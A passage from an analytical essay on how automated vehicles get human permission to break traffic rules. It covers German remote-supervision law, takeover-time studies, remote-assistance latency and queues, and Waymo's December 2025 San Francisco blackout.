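Suppose instead that the supervisor had to approve a particular gap. She sees 120 m of clear road, which is just enough, and takes four seconds to look and press the button. In that time, a car that came into view as she began to look travels about 55 m, so the gap is now far too short. Latency shortens it a little further. If she approves only the crossing, neither delay matters much, because the vehicle measures the gap again just before it pulls out. Even if she took thirty seconds, the vehicle would only have to wait longer.

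Such a permission needs a time limit, because the lorry may drive off or the police may arrive and start directing traffic. Sections 1e and 1f do not fix how long a release remains valid. A developer could make it lapse after a minute or two, or as soon as somebody walks into the planned path, and have the vehicle send a new request. The permission should also cover only a particular stretch of road. If there is a queue in front of the lorry, a general permission to "go round" could let the vehicle travel 300 m in the oncoming lane instead of 30 m.

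The division fails when the vehicle misses whatever makes the gap unsafe. The sensors may not detect a motorcyclist approaching out of low sun, or a child standing out of sight in front of the lorry and about to run. The vehicle finds a gap and pulls out. The check under no. 5 offers little protection, because it relies on the same sensors that missed the danger. The ordinance also requires the vehicle to detect other road users, predict their movements and choose a suitable manoeuvre. That rule ought to make such failures rarer, but it can't help when detection fails.

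The supervisor might have seen the motorcyclist, but if her training taught her that timing is the vehicle's job, she may already have turned to the next request. Even if she is still watching, her main option is to deactivate the system (no. 8). The vehicle then has to reach a minimal risk condition, perhaps from the middle of the oncoming lane.

She should therefore judge the place as well as the rule. She can't confirm that the gap is safe at a given second, but she can consider whether the vehicle's sensors are likely to detect everything that matters there. A bend, a row of parked vans and low sun all last long enough for her to take them into account. If too little of the road is visible, she should refuse permission, even if she is sure the lorry has broken down.

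A cautious vehicle can also fail in the opposite way, by finding no gap at all. In steady traffic it may wait for ten minutes, even though an oncoming driver has stopped and flashed her headlights to let it through. A human driver would probably accept the offer. The supervisor may then be tempted to tell the vehicle to go now, which returns the fast judgement to the person who sees the road with a delay. It would be better for the supervisor to answer a factual question about what the other driver means while the vehicle keeps checking whether the lane is clear.

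### When nobody answers

In the German procedure, the vehicle stops and may cross the line only after the supervisor has released the manoeuvre, so no answer counts as a refusal. If the vehicle loses its radio link, it must also go into a minimal risk condition (no. 10), although Kleemann and Arzt asked whether it has to do so at once or only after a set interval. Treating no answer as a refusal is right whenever a mistaken refusal causes only delay.

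While the vehicle is stopped, the supervisor must immediately contact the passengers and take the measures needed to keep traffic safe (§ 1f(2) no. 4). According to the explanatory notes, these measures include making sure that the vehicle does not obstruct traffic and, if necessary, making an emergency call. But the supervisor may be the person who isn't answering the vehicle's request. Operators therefore need a way to pass unanswered requests to somebody else, and a recorded message that tells passengers why the vehicle has stopped.

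When stopping is itself dangerous, where the vehicle stops matters a great deal. If a bend hides the lorry until drivers are 80 m away, a vehicle that stops 40 m short of it leaves the next driver only 40 m in which to notice and brake. In that case the vehicle should stop closer to the lorry, even though this leaves less room to pull out.

Planning can avoid some of these situations. The explanatory notes suggest that stretches of road with ungated level crossings might be unsuitable for approval as operating areas. They also explain that a minimal risk condition does not always require emergency braking. Depending on how serious the problem is, the vehicle may continue to the next place where it can stop.

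The case is harder if the vehicle can reach the safer place only by breaking a rule, for instance when there is a lay-by just beyond the lorry. The notes allow the vehicle to drive slowly to a lay-by, but only after the supervisor has released the manoeuvre. If the supervisor does not answer, the vehicle must both obey the traffic rules (§ 1e(2) no. 2) and stop in the safest possible place (§ 1d(4)), and these sections do not rank the two duties.

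The principles of D'Amato and colleagues would not help much, because they apply only when a collision is imminent. By the time a car comes round the bend too fast, it is too late for a stationary vehicle to move away. At a gentle acceleration of 1.5 m/s², the stationary vehicle would cover less than 7 m in three seconds.

A legislature could instead permit a narrow exception in advance. For example, if a vehicle has stopped just after a bend or the brow of a hill and nobody has answered for a minute, it could move at walking pace to the nearest refuge, as long as its sensors cover the whole path and show that it is clear.

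A reasonable objection is that an operator with too few supervisors would leave more requests unanswered, which would give its vehicles more freedom to break rules. The exception should therefore cover only the move to safety, so that an operator who wants its vehicles to complete their trips still has to pay somebody to answer.

### European and UN rules

European Union approval does not seem to replace the German procedure. The Road Traffic Act accepts a type approval under EU Regulation 2022/1426 instead of a German operating permit, and the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport lists this as one of four routes onto German roads. But § 1e(1) of the Act also requires a vehicle to meet other conditions, including the technical requirements of § 1e(2). On this wording, a manufacturer with an EU approval still has to equip its vehicles to stop, propose a manoeuvre and request permission.

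According to the ministry, Germany created the supervisor's role to comply with the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968 and a UN resolution of 2018, especially with regard to deactivating the vehicle. The role seems to exist mainly because somebody must be able to switch the system off, and less because of any finding that people judge traffic rules well from a distance. Kleemann and Arzt were not convinced that the resolution covers a person outside the vehicle. They thought the role might become unnecessary if the international rules changed, or a model for other countries if it worked.

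In June 2026 a committee of the UN forum on vehicle regulations approved a new regulation on automated driving systems (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*), but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted after six months, which is the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

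Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* reports that manufacturers will have to provide evidence from simulations, test tracks and real roads that their systems can perform the whole driving task safely while complying with the applicable traffic rules. The UN rules, like the German Act, therefore start from the requirement to obey traffic rules. However, GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working group lists remote assistance among the subjects that the original versions do not address. For now, a country that wants a person to approve breaking a traffic rule will probably have to write its own procedure.

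## How much time a driver in the car has

In Germany, an in-car driver can't just approve a path round the lorry, as a remote supervisor can, but has to take over the whole car. If she has been reading, she has six things to do:

1. notice the takeover request
2. look up at the road
3. put down what she is holding and get her hands and feet back to the controls
4. understand the scene
5. judge whether breaking the rule is justified
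6. act, by crossing the line or staying behind it

These steps overlap, since most people can reach for the wheel while they look up. Researchers have timed the first three steps in great detail but have studied the fourth much less. None of the experiments described below asked drivers whether breaking a rule was justified.

### Getting hold of the controls

The usual measure is *takeover time*, which runs from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Many researchers count a steering angle of 2 degrees or a brake pedal 10% of the way down as braking or steering. A driver can do either before she has understood much of the scene, so a takeover time of three seconds doesn't mean that she decided what to do in three seconds.

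*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The experiments produced 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one of the fastest conditions, people braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest, the car counted down 60 seconds to the handover, and drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds.

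Drivers evidently take over more slowly when they have more time. In experiments that compared short and long time budgets, the average takeover time was 1.35 seconds longer with the long budget. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how fast a driver can respond and how fast she wants to. If there is no hurry, she checks the mirrors and adjusts her seat first. A short takeover time may therefore mean only that the situation was alarming, and in several experiments drivers who responded quickly also braked or steered dangerously hard.

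Drivers also took 1.33 seconds longer to take over if they had been holding a phone or tablet, but only 0.29 seconds longer if they had been looking at something without holding it. They were a second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment. Most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, so their averages may underestimate the time needed by a driver who hasn't had to take over in months. Age had no consistent effect, although researchers have tested few drivers over 80.

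Zhang and colleagues also recorded how complicated the driver's response had to be. Takeover times averaged 2.66 seconds when drivers had to choose between braking and steering, and 3.43 seconds when they only had to keep the car in its lane on a straight road. The experimenters mostly put these choices into emergencies, when drivers hurry, so the shorter average doesn't show that having to choose makes people faster.

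### The slow drivers

Some drivers took much longer than average to respond, and the averages exclude participants who never responded. Zhang and colleagues point out that the risk of a collision depends on the slowest drivers, such as somebody who has fallen asleep, so they decline to derive a safe time budget from their own data.

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied takeovers without time pressure. Twenty-six people in a driving simulator either read a newspaper or monitored the system until it prompted them to take control. According to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, they were aged 20 to 52 and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over at a simulated 70 mph (113 km/h). At that speed, the car covers about 60 m in the shortest time and about 800 m in the longest. Drivers who were reading took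 longer, and their times varied more.

The slowest driver could probably have taken over faster in an emergency, so 25.7 seconds doesn't show how quickly people can respond. But once the car has stopped, the lorry is not much of an emergency, and an unhurried takeover is a better model for it than a sudden one. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the researchers advised designers to consider the whole range of times, not just the average.

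Real cars may give different results from simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles, including an analysis of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. The average takeover time for each manufacturer ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds. These were presumably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the figure does little to predict how quickly a driver reading a newspaper would respond.

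### Understanding the scene

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) tested how long people take to understand a traffic scene, without giving them a steering wheel or pedals. They showed 34 people animated clips of three-lane traffic, lasting from 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants marked where the other cars were on a plan of the road and indicated how fast each had been going relative to their own car. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, when the improvement levelled off, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

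This matters for passing the lorry, because the driver has to judge how fast an oncoming car is approaching. But the result doesn't transfer directly, since the participants had to keep track of several cars at once and the driver behind the lorry may have only one to watch.

In *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making* (2020), Lu, Happee and de Winter studied a situation closer to the lorry case. Their 32 participants watched clips of 1 to 20 seconds, some of which showed a stationary car blocking the lane ahead. After each clip, they decided whether to brake, swerve left, swerve right or leave the car to the automation, and then reconstructed the scene. The presence of a hazard had little effect on how well they reconstructed it, except in the one-second clips. People who reconstructed the scene well were only somewhat more likely to make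 the right decision. A driver can therefore know where all the cars are and still choose badly, so the time she needs for situation awareness may differ from the time she needs to make a good decision.

The driver also has to anticipate dangers she can't see yet, such as a child standing in front of the lorry. In the simulator experiment *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, some drivers were in control throughout, while others got control back 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before they reached a hidden hazard. The drivers who got control back needed at least eight seconds to anticipate the hazard as well as those who had been in control throughout.

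Much shorter warnings can leave too little time even for steering. In the study that Bonnefon and colleagues cite, a 2008 conference paper by Flemisch and colleagues, nobody got round a curve with two seconds' warning. *Tunneled In* (2017) describes a similar experiment with 30 people who were busy with another task when the automation failed 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a curve. Few of those with two seconds got round it safely, but most of those with five or eight did. The poor results at two seconds are to be expected, because the average takeover takes longer than that.

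### How much time to add

In the examples that Liang and colleagues collected, experimenters who compared several time budgets recommended between 5 and 15 seconds. The recommendations differ partly because the experimenters had different aims. One team tried six budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and chose 10 as a compromise between safety and efficiency. Another asked older people about the warnings and found that they preferred 45 seconds to 15.

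Liang and colleagues propose calculating the budget for each occasion:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The car would predict the takeover time from the traffic and from sensors that register where the driver is looking and whether her hands are on the wheel. The *takeover buffer* is extra time the designers add so that she doesn't have to hurry and a small error in the prediction isn't dangerous. Liang and colleagues subtracted the average takeover times from the recommended budgets and found an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

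In a 2024 experiment at 60 km/h, close to the speed on the lorry's street, drivers given 15 seconds took the controls after about three seconds on average, hardly later than with 7 seconds. The experimenters still recommended 15 seconds, so the other twelve must have been useful for something besides taking the controls.

Liang and colleagues also warn against time budgets that are too long. A driver who gets a request long before she can see the reason for it may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. This concern is sensible on a motorway, but weaker when the car has already stopped and the driver can see a lorry through the windscreen.

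A larger problem for the non-compliance decision is how to judge a takeover. Liang and colleagues found no generally accepted standard. Some researchers measure lane-keeping or how close the car came to a collision, while others measure how comfortable the driver felt. The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion, because a driver who brakes very hard keeps well clear of the obstacle but has an unpleasant experience. A driver who smoothly crosses a solid line on an empty street would do well on all these measures, even if she had no good reason to cross it or never checked that the street was empty.

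### The lorry at 50 km/h

At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 m every second. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes 32 m, so a car that sees the lorry from 80 m can travel another 48 m before braking, which gives it about 3.5 seconds. To stop 10 m short and leave room to pull out later, it must start braking within 2.7 seconds. Emergency braking at 8 m/s² would extend the 3.5-second limit to 4.9 seconds, but it would alarm everyone in the car and might surprise the driver behind.

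The statistical model of Zhang and colleagues roughly indicates how far the driver has got by then. Suppose she is at level 3, hears the request in an urgent situation, and has been looking at a screen fixed to the dashboard. The model predicts an average takeover time of 2.15 seconds. Holding a phone instead multiplies this by 1.26, and having to consider other road users multiplies it by 1.20, which gives about 3.3 seconds. An average driver with a phone would therefore take the controls at about the moment the car has to brake. She would hardly have begun to think about the line, and a slower driver would still be putting down the phone.

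The car should therefore slow down by itself as it sends the request, so that she doesn't have to decide while it is moving. If it brakes gently, at 1.4 m/s², from the moment it detects the lorry, it stops 10 m short of it after ten seconds. She has those ten seconds to decide, plus however long the car can safely stand there.

How long the driver needs after that is partly guesswork. She might take three seconds to reach the controls and another 7 to 12 to take in where everything is. She then needs more time to judge the speed of the traffic, work out whether the lorry has broken down, and decide whether there is a safety reason for passing it. Half a minute in total seems a cautious guess, but no experiment has confirmed it.

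The half-minute isn't enough if she spends it looking at the wrong things. She may watch the lorry for 25 seconds and then glance at the oncoming lane just before she pulls out. Because she is now driving, she also has to choose a gap in the traffic herself. She would do better to decide first whether crossing is justified, and then give the traffic her full attention.

Zhang and colleagues recommend giving drivers more time through longer-range sensors or radio messages between vehicles. A message from a car that has already met the lorry could reach the driver while she is still several streets away. She could then take over calmly, or choose another route and avoid the decision.

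### The warning that the rules require

The best-known figure for a driver's warning is ten seconds, which comes from UN Regulation No. 157 on level 3 automated lane keeping systems. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must bring itself to a stop, but it normally can't begin this manoeuvre until ten seconds after the request started. It must make the request more insistent within four seconds. The car may begin the manoeuvre at once if it or the system has a severe fault.

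The ten seconds are therefore how long the car must wait for the driver to respond. She isn't guaranteed that much time before every hazard. If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or swerve without her. For events known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system has to send the request early enough that the car can stop before reaching them if she doesn't respond.

If the car keeps its speed, it covers 139 m in ten seconds at 50 km/h and 278 m at 100 km/h. The journalist Christoph Schwarzer reports in *Autonomous driving in Germany* that the UN rules permit these systems at up to 130 km/h, and that Mercedes offers one that works at up to 95 km/h. At those speeds, the car covers 361 m and 264 m in ten seconds. If it brakes evenly to a standstill over the ten seconds, it covers half the distance, or 69 m from 50 km/h and 139 m from 100 km/h.

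The lorry is visible from 80 m, which is less than six seconds away at a steady 50 km/h. To give the driver ten seconds' warning at that speed, the car would have to make the request 59 m before the lorry came into view. It can only give that much warning by slowing down or by learning about the lorry from another source.

Regulation No. 157 doesn't apply to the lorry's street. It covers roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The ten-second figure therefore comes from roads where the driver has less to look at than in a town. The barrier also prevents drivers from using the oncoming lane to pass a lorry. The nearest equivalent on such a road is probably a crash that blocks every lane and leaves only the hard shoulder free.

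The current German Road Traffic Act does not specify the length of the driver's "sufficient time reserve" (§ 1a(2) no. 5). A ten-second reserve can still become binding through § 1a(3), which requires the automated function either to comply with the international rules that describe it and apply in Germany or to have a special European type approval.

The Act doesn't specify what the time has to be sufficient for. A manufacturer could argue that it covers only the physical takeover, and three or four seconds might then be enough for most drivers. But if the car hands over because it can't continue the journey lawfully, the driver must also decide whether to break a traffic rule. The time reserve would hardly be sufficient for that if it ended before she understood the scene. The safest reading is that the car should already have stopped, or have plenty of room to stop, when she takes over.

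Under § 1b, the driver may turn away from the traffic but must remain alert enough to take over at any time. Schwarzer writes that the driver of the Mercedes may read or sleep. Reading fits the wording of § 1b, but sleeping does not.

She must also take over without a request if she notices, or if it is obvious, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. In that case she is not guaranteed any time reserve. Suppose she looks up from her book and sees that the car has left the motorway and is still driving itself along an ordinary street. She has to take over without delay, in whatever time the traffic allows. Whether she may look around for a few seconds first will affect her liability if something goes wrong.

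### When the driver has to stop a breach

A level 2 driver should already be looking at the road. In Zhang and colleagues' data, takeover times averaged 2.14 seconds at level 2 and 2.80 seconds at level 3 and above. But when a level 2 system starts to break a traffic rule, it may do so without asking the driver, who then has to recognise this and stop it.

A car approaching a red light at 50 km/h has to start braking 32 m before the stop line if it brakes gently. Until then, a system that has missed the light behaves like one that has seen it. If the driver brakes firmly, at 6 m/s², she can stop in 16 m. She therefore has 16 m, or about 1.2 seconds, between the point where the car should have started to brake and the point where she must brake firmly.

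Zhang and colleagues' model predicts an average takeover time of about 1.8 seconds for an attentive level 2 driver in an urgent situation without an audible warning. A driver who reacted that fast and braked firmly would stop about 9 m beyond the line, possibly in the path of crossing traffic. In practice, the driver might take longer, because a car failing to brake is harder to notice than most of the events in the experiments. She may also wait a moment to see whether the system is just braking late.

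She has slightly more time if the car has stopped at the red light and then sets off by mistake. If it accelerates at 1.5 m/s² and the first lane of cross traffic is 5 m ahead, she must brake within about 2.3 seconds. But she may assume that the light has changed and look up at the signal before braking.

With the lorry, stopping the breach too late can be worse than allowing it. If the system steers across the solid line and the driver brakes halfway, she may stop beside the lorry in the oncoming lane. Once the car is in that lane, it no longer matters much whether crossing was justified, and she has to decide whether it is quicker to finish the manoeuvre or drop back. At 50 km/h, the car covers the 30 m in the oncoming lane in little more than two seconds.

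In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into "Full Self-Driving", Tesla's level 2 system, covering about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA had 58 reports of traffic violations with the system switched on, including driving through red lights and entering the oncoming lane. By December 2025, the number of reports had risen to about 80.

Some drivers complained that the system had given no warning, and NHTSA noted that some incidents seemed to leave little opportunity to intervene. The agency therefore set out to examine the warnings and the time drivers had to respond. The reports can't show how often such violations happen, because some are unverified complaints and drivers who intervene in time have less reason to report anything. But they include the kinds of error that, according to the red-light calculation, leave the driver about a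 second to respond.

Tesla, like other level 2 manufacturers, holds that the driver must supervise and remains responsible. This is reasonable for errors that develop slowly, such as drifting towards the edge of a lane, but much less convincing for a missed red light. The driver could brake at every red light before the system does, but then she gains little from having it. And if the system has stopped correctly a thousand times, most people will wait for it to do so again.

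Monitoring the driver doesn't solve this problem. Schwarzer describes a BMW system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses eye tracking to make sure they are paying attention. This should help them notice an error sooner, but the car will still reach the stop line just as quickly.

If a level 2 system detects that its planned path would break a rule, it can ask the driver before it starts, and stay in its lane unless she agrees. She could then look for oncoming traffic while the car waits behind the lorry, and a late answer would only delay the car. The system can't ask her about a red light it hasn't detected, so the developers have to make that error rare enough that nobody's safety depends on her reacting in 1.2 seconds.

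## How much time a remote supervisor has

The driver behind the lorry can at least look around the street she is in. A remote supervisor has probably never seen it, and may be dealing with a vehicle in another city when the request arrives. The time until the vehicle has her answer is

T = W + L₁ + U + J + A + L₂

W is the wait for a free supervisor, and L₁ is the latency in sending her the picture. U is the time she needs to understand the scene, J the time to judge it, and A the time to enter the answer. L₂ is the latency in sending the answer back.

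The supervisor's answer is useful only if T is shorter than the time budget. In the lorry example, a supervisor can rarely help before the vehicle has stopped. Once it has stopped, the time budget lasts until waiting becomes dangerous or too disruptive.

Operators design their vehicles so that a late answer does not endanger the vehicle itself. If no supervisor responds to one of Aurora's driverless lorries in the United States, the lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). But this may not help an ambulance stuck behind a vehicle with nowhere to pull over.

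### Understanding an unfamiliar street

Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described the steps of remote assistance. The supervisor receives a notification, checks and confirms it, and only then connects to the vehicle and assesses the situation. One expert said that remote driving is profitable only if people do something else while they wait, such as monitoring the fleet. A supervisor who works this way has to stop another task before she can start on the lorry.

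She also perceives less of the scene than a driver would. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) points out that distance and latency make it very hard for a remote operator to gauge speed, acceleration and the slope of the road. This matters most for remote driving, but a supervisor who approves a path also needs to know roughly how fast traffic is moving.

The experiments suggest that trained people can cope. For *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), researchers built a prototype workstation and tested it with 34 people whose professional background would qualify them as remote supervisors under German law. Participants dealt with typical requests in a simulation while doing a second task. They gained sufficient situation awareness and resolved the scenarios "quickly". That is encouraging, but "quickly" is too imprecise for an operator to work out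 how many people to hire.

Several vehicles may also need the same person at the same time. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people guided automated vehicles past road works, with up to four vehicles making requests at once. Each participant tried path planning, trajectory guidance and waypoint guidance. If four requests arrive together and one person handles them in turn, taking 20 seconds for each, the fourth vehicle gets its answer after 80 seconds.

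The calculations below assume that a supervisor takes 20 seconds to answer a request, unless another figure is given. That is three seconds to open the request, ten to understand the scene, five to judge it and two to enter the answer. The ten seconds are based on the range of 7 to 12 seconds in Lu and colleagues' experiment with traffic clips, where participants only watched, as a supervisor does. The five seconds for judging are a guess, and an unusual case could easily take a minute.

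Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, gives a much vaguer figure. In its letter of February 2026 to the US senator Edward Markey, it wrote that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", including latency and the supervisor's work. This average covers everything from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle, so it is a poor guide to how long the non-compliance decision takes. The average could also be this short even if some waits were very long. If 99 requests out of 100 took five seconds and the last took ten minutes, the average would be about 11 seconds.

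### Latency

Markey wrote to seven companies to ask how they use remote supervisors. Among other things, he asked for the average and worst-case time between a vehicle's request and a person starting to deal with it. In its letter, Waymo defines latency more narrowly, as the time information takes to travel between the vehicle and the supervisor. By this definition, the median is about 150 milliseconds one way for the American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

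*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the inquiry, compares the companies' one-way latencies. Some of the figures come from later correspondence and do not appear in the published letters.

| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | none given | none given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the supervisor, 80 ms back | none published |
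| Nuro | 200 ms | none published |
| Tesla | none given | none given |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | none published |
| Zoox | none published | 333 ms |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey regards the variation between companies as a safety risk, because each seems to have set its own limit. It stresses that Waymo's latency is two-thirds higher at its centres abroad than at its American ones. Waymo replies that network layout matters more than physical distance, since its two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency.

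Both are right about the figures, but the difference hardly matters for a stationary vehicle. Assuming that latency is the same in both directions, the round trip takes 0.3 seconds with an American centre and 0.5 seconds with one abroad. If the supervisor takes 20 seconds, the total is 20.3 or 20.5 seconds. Even May Mobility's worst case would add only one second. A slightly delayed picture also does little harm, as long as the vehicle chooses the gap itself.

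The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that neither research nor a federal standard has established a limit for advice and approvals. Tesla is the main concern because it allows remote driving but gave no latency figure. According to its letter, its supervisors may drive a car remotely as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h). At that speed the car covers about 1.3 m in 300 milliseconds, which is tolerable on an empty street but not beside a pedestrian.

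Waymo has a more limited tool that can move a stopped vehicle off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. At that speed, the vehicle would travel about 27 cm in 300 milliseconds. As of February 2026, the company had not used the tool outside training.

A failed connection is more serious than a slow one. Several companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles seek a minimal risk condition when the connection fails. His office sees this as evidence that the vehicles depend on people, and for the hard cases it is, because a vehicle that can stop without help may still need help to continue.

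### The queue

According to Waymo's letter, the company has a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles and about 70 supervisors on duty worldwide. That is about 43 vehicles for each supervisor on duty, or fewer if part of the fleet is parked. About half of its supervisors work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in two cities in the Philippines.

The 70 are the people on duty at any one time, not the whole workforce, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employs 70. Keeping 70 people on duty day and night, at 40 hours a week each, takes almost 300 employees.

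Waymo's supervisors respond to requests instead of monitoring vehicles continuously, which would be far too much work with 43 vehicles per person. They wait in a common pool and take the next request for which they are certified. The company states that its vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. If each answer takes 20 seconds, 70 people can give 210 answers a minute, so most vehicles will hardly wait as long as requests arrive fairly evenly and well below that rate.

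The trouble starts when many vehicles need help at the same moment. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles send a request at once, all 70 supervisors are free and qualified to answer, each answer takes 20 seconds, and no vehicle withdraws its request or sends another. The time to clear the queue is

1,000 × 20 s / 70 ≈ 286 s ≈ 4.8 minutes

On average, a vehicle would get its answer after about two and a half minutes, and nearly 600 vehicles would wait more than two minutes.

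By the same calculation, latency contributes little. If all 70 supervisors worked abroad instead of in the United States, each answer would take 0.2 seconds longer, which would add about three seconds to the 4.8 minutes. Cutting the average answer from 20 seconds to 15 would save more than a minute. In his inquiry, Markey would have learned more about safety from each company's longest queue than from its latency.

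The companies disclosed very little about their queues. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that all seven refused to reveal how often supervisors intervene, and without that figure nobody outside a company can tell whether it has enough supervisors. Waymo also treats the ratio of supervisors to vehicles as confidential, though its letter gives the two numbers needed for a rough estimate. Motional evaluates its supervisors partly by how long they take to connect and to resolve a request, but did not publish the times.

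Zoox described the most useful precaution. The company monitors in real time how busy its supervisors are and, if necessary, calls in more of them, transfers sessions to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available to passengers.

Better software also shortens the queue of requests. According to Motional's letter, about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, which presumably included vehicles like the lorry. By 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%, because the vehicles had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These shares don't show how far the total number of requests fell.

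Waymo's staffing figures may already be out of date. The company was operating in six cities in February 2026, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported 15 in August.

### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its vehicles to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but a vehicle sometimes requests confirmation from a remote supervisor first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed the answers.

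The supervisors were mostly confirming that it was safe and appropriate to go, and were not approving a breach of a traffic rule. The queue is still relevant because a vehicle that needed permission to cross a solid line would probably have waited for the same people.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that on 9 January Waymo refused to tell the California Public Utilities Commission how many vehicles had stalled, because it considered the number a trade secret. Three weeks later it disclosed the number voluntarily.

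According to that filing (Waymo, 2026), some signals were dark from noon, but the vehicles had no notable difficulty at first. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed the usual volume, and supervisors took longer to answer. Some vehicles stood still at dark junctions while they waited. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo says, it suspended its ride service and hurried to park the vehicles or return them to the depot.

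Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the Commission defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which a vehicle can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the vehicle in the rest. Waymo adds that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as congestion, and that it is not always certain whether the vehicle needed help.

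KQED and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Both seem to have counted each stop as a separate vehicle, since only 829 vehicles were there.

The queue calculation doesn't explain the evening well. If each of the 829 vehicles had one request open and 70 supervisors took 20 seconds over each, they would have cleared the queue in about four minutes. Even if all 7,000 crossings had fallen within one hour and required an answer, the work would have taken 39 of the 70 supervisor-hours available.

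Some of the assumptions must therefore be wrong for that evening. The number of supervisors on duty comes from a letter written two months later, and fewer may have been working in December. Not all of them were necessarily certified for this kind of request, and some were presumably helping vehicles in other cities. The answers may also have taken much longer than 20 seconds, because a dark junction full of cars, pedestrians and police officers is hard to understand. To use invented numbers as an illustration, 25 supervisors taking 45 seconds per answer would need about 25 minutes to clear 829 requests, so having fewer supervisors and slower answers can quickly make a tolerable wait intolerable.

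Robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, as Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed in pictures. A blocked vehicle can't leave even after a supervisor has approved its path, and it may have to send a new request when the road clears. The order in which supervisors answer requests therefore matters as well as their speed. If the vehicle at the front of the blockage is twentieth in the queue of requests, the 19 answers before it may achieve nothing.

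In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right. It was sensible for each vehicle to wait for confirmation when uncertain, but Waymo failed to plan for hundreds of them doing so at once, even though a power cut is one of the more predictable emergencies in a city with earthquakes.

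### What Waymo changed

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, when its fleet was much smaller. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the vehicles more context, so they send fewer requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase.

Such changes can achieve more than hiring. A company would need 333 supervisors on duty to answer 1,000 simultaneous requests within a minute, at 20 seconds each. If the blackout marker let nine in ten vehicles proceed without asking, the existing 70 supervisors could answer the remaining 100 requests in about half a minute.

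The marker also makes it more reasonable for the vehicle to proceed without asking a person. When the whole district has lost power, a signal that looks dark probably is dark, so the vehicle can be surer that going is right. Waiting also does more harm than usual because the streets are already jammed. When the power returns, however, a vehicle might treat a working signal as dead while cross traffic has a green light. Operators should therefore remove the marker promptly, and the vehicle should still look for a lit signal.

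According to SFCTA, Waymo said at a hearing in March 2026 that it had also created a form of triage, which puts urgent problems first. In the example with 1,000 vehicles, moving one request from the end of the queue to the front gets that vehicle its answer more than four minutes sooner and delays the others by only about 0.3 seconds on average. Triage works only if somebody knows which vehicle is blocking the ambulance.

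KQED reports that Waymo also improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but would not say how many more people it can now add. The company also didn't tell the hearing how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic. A manager said that the supervisors' location had no bearing on the outage, which fits the latency figures. He also said that Waymo can add supervisors as demand rises, but this is harder to accept because the company evidently didn't add enough in December.

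### Who pays for the wait

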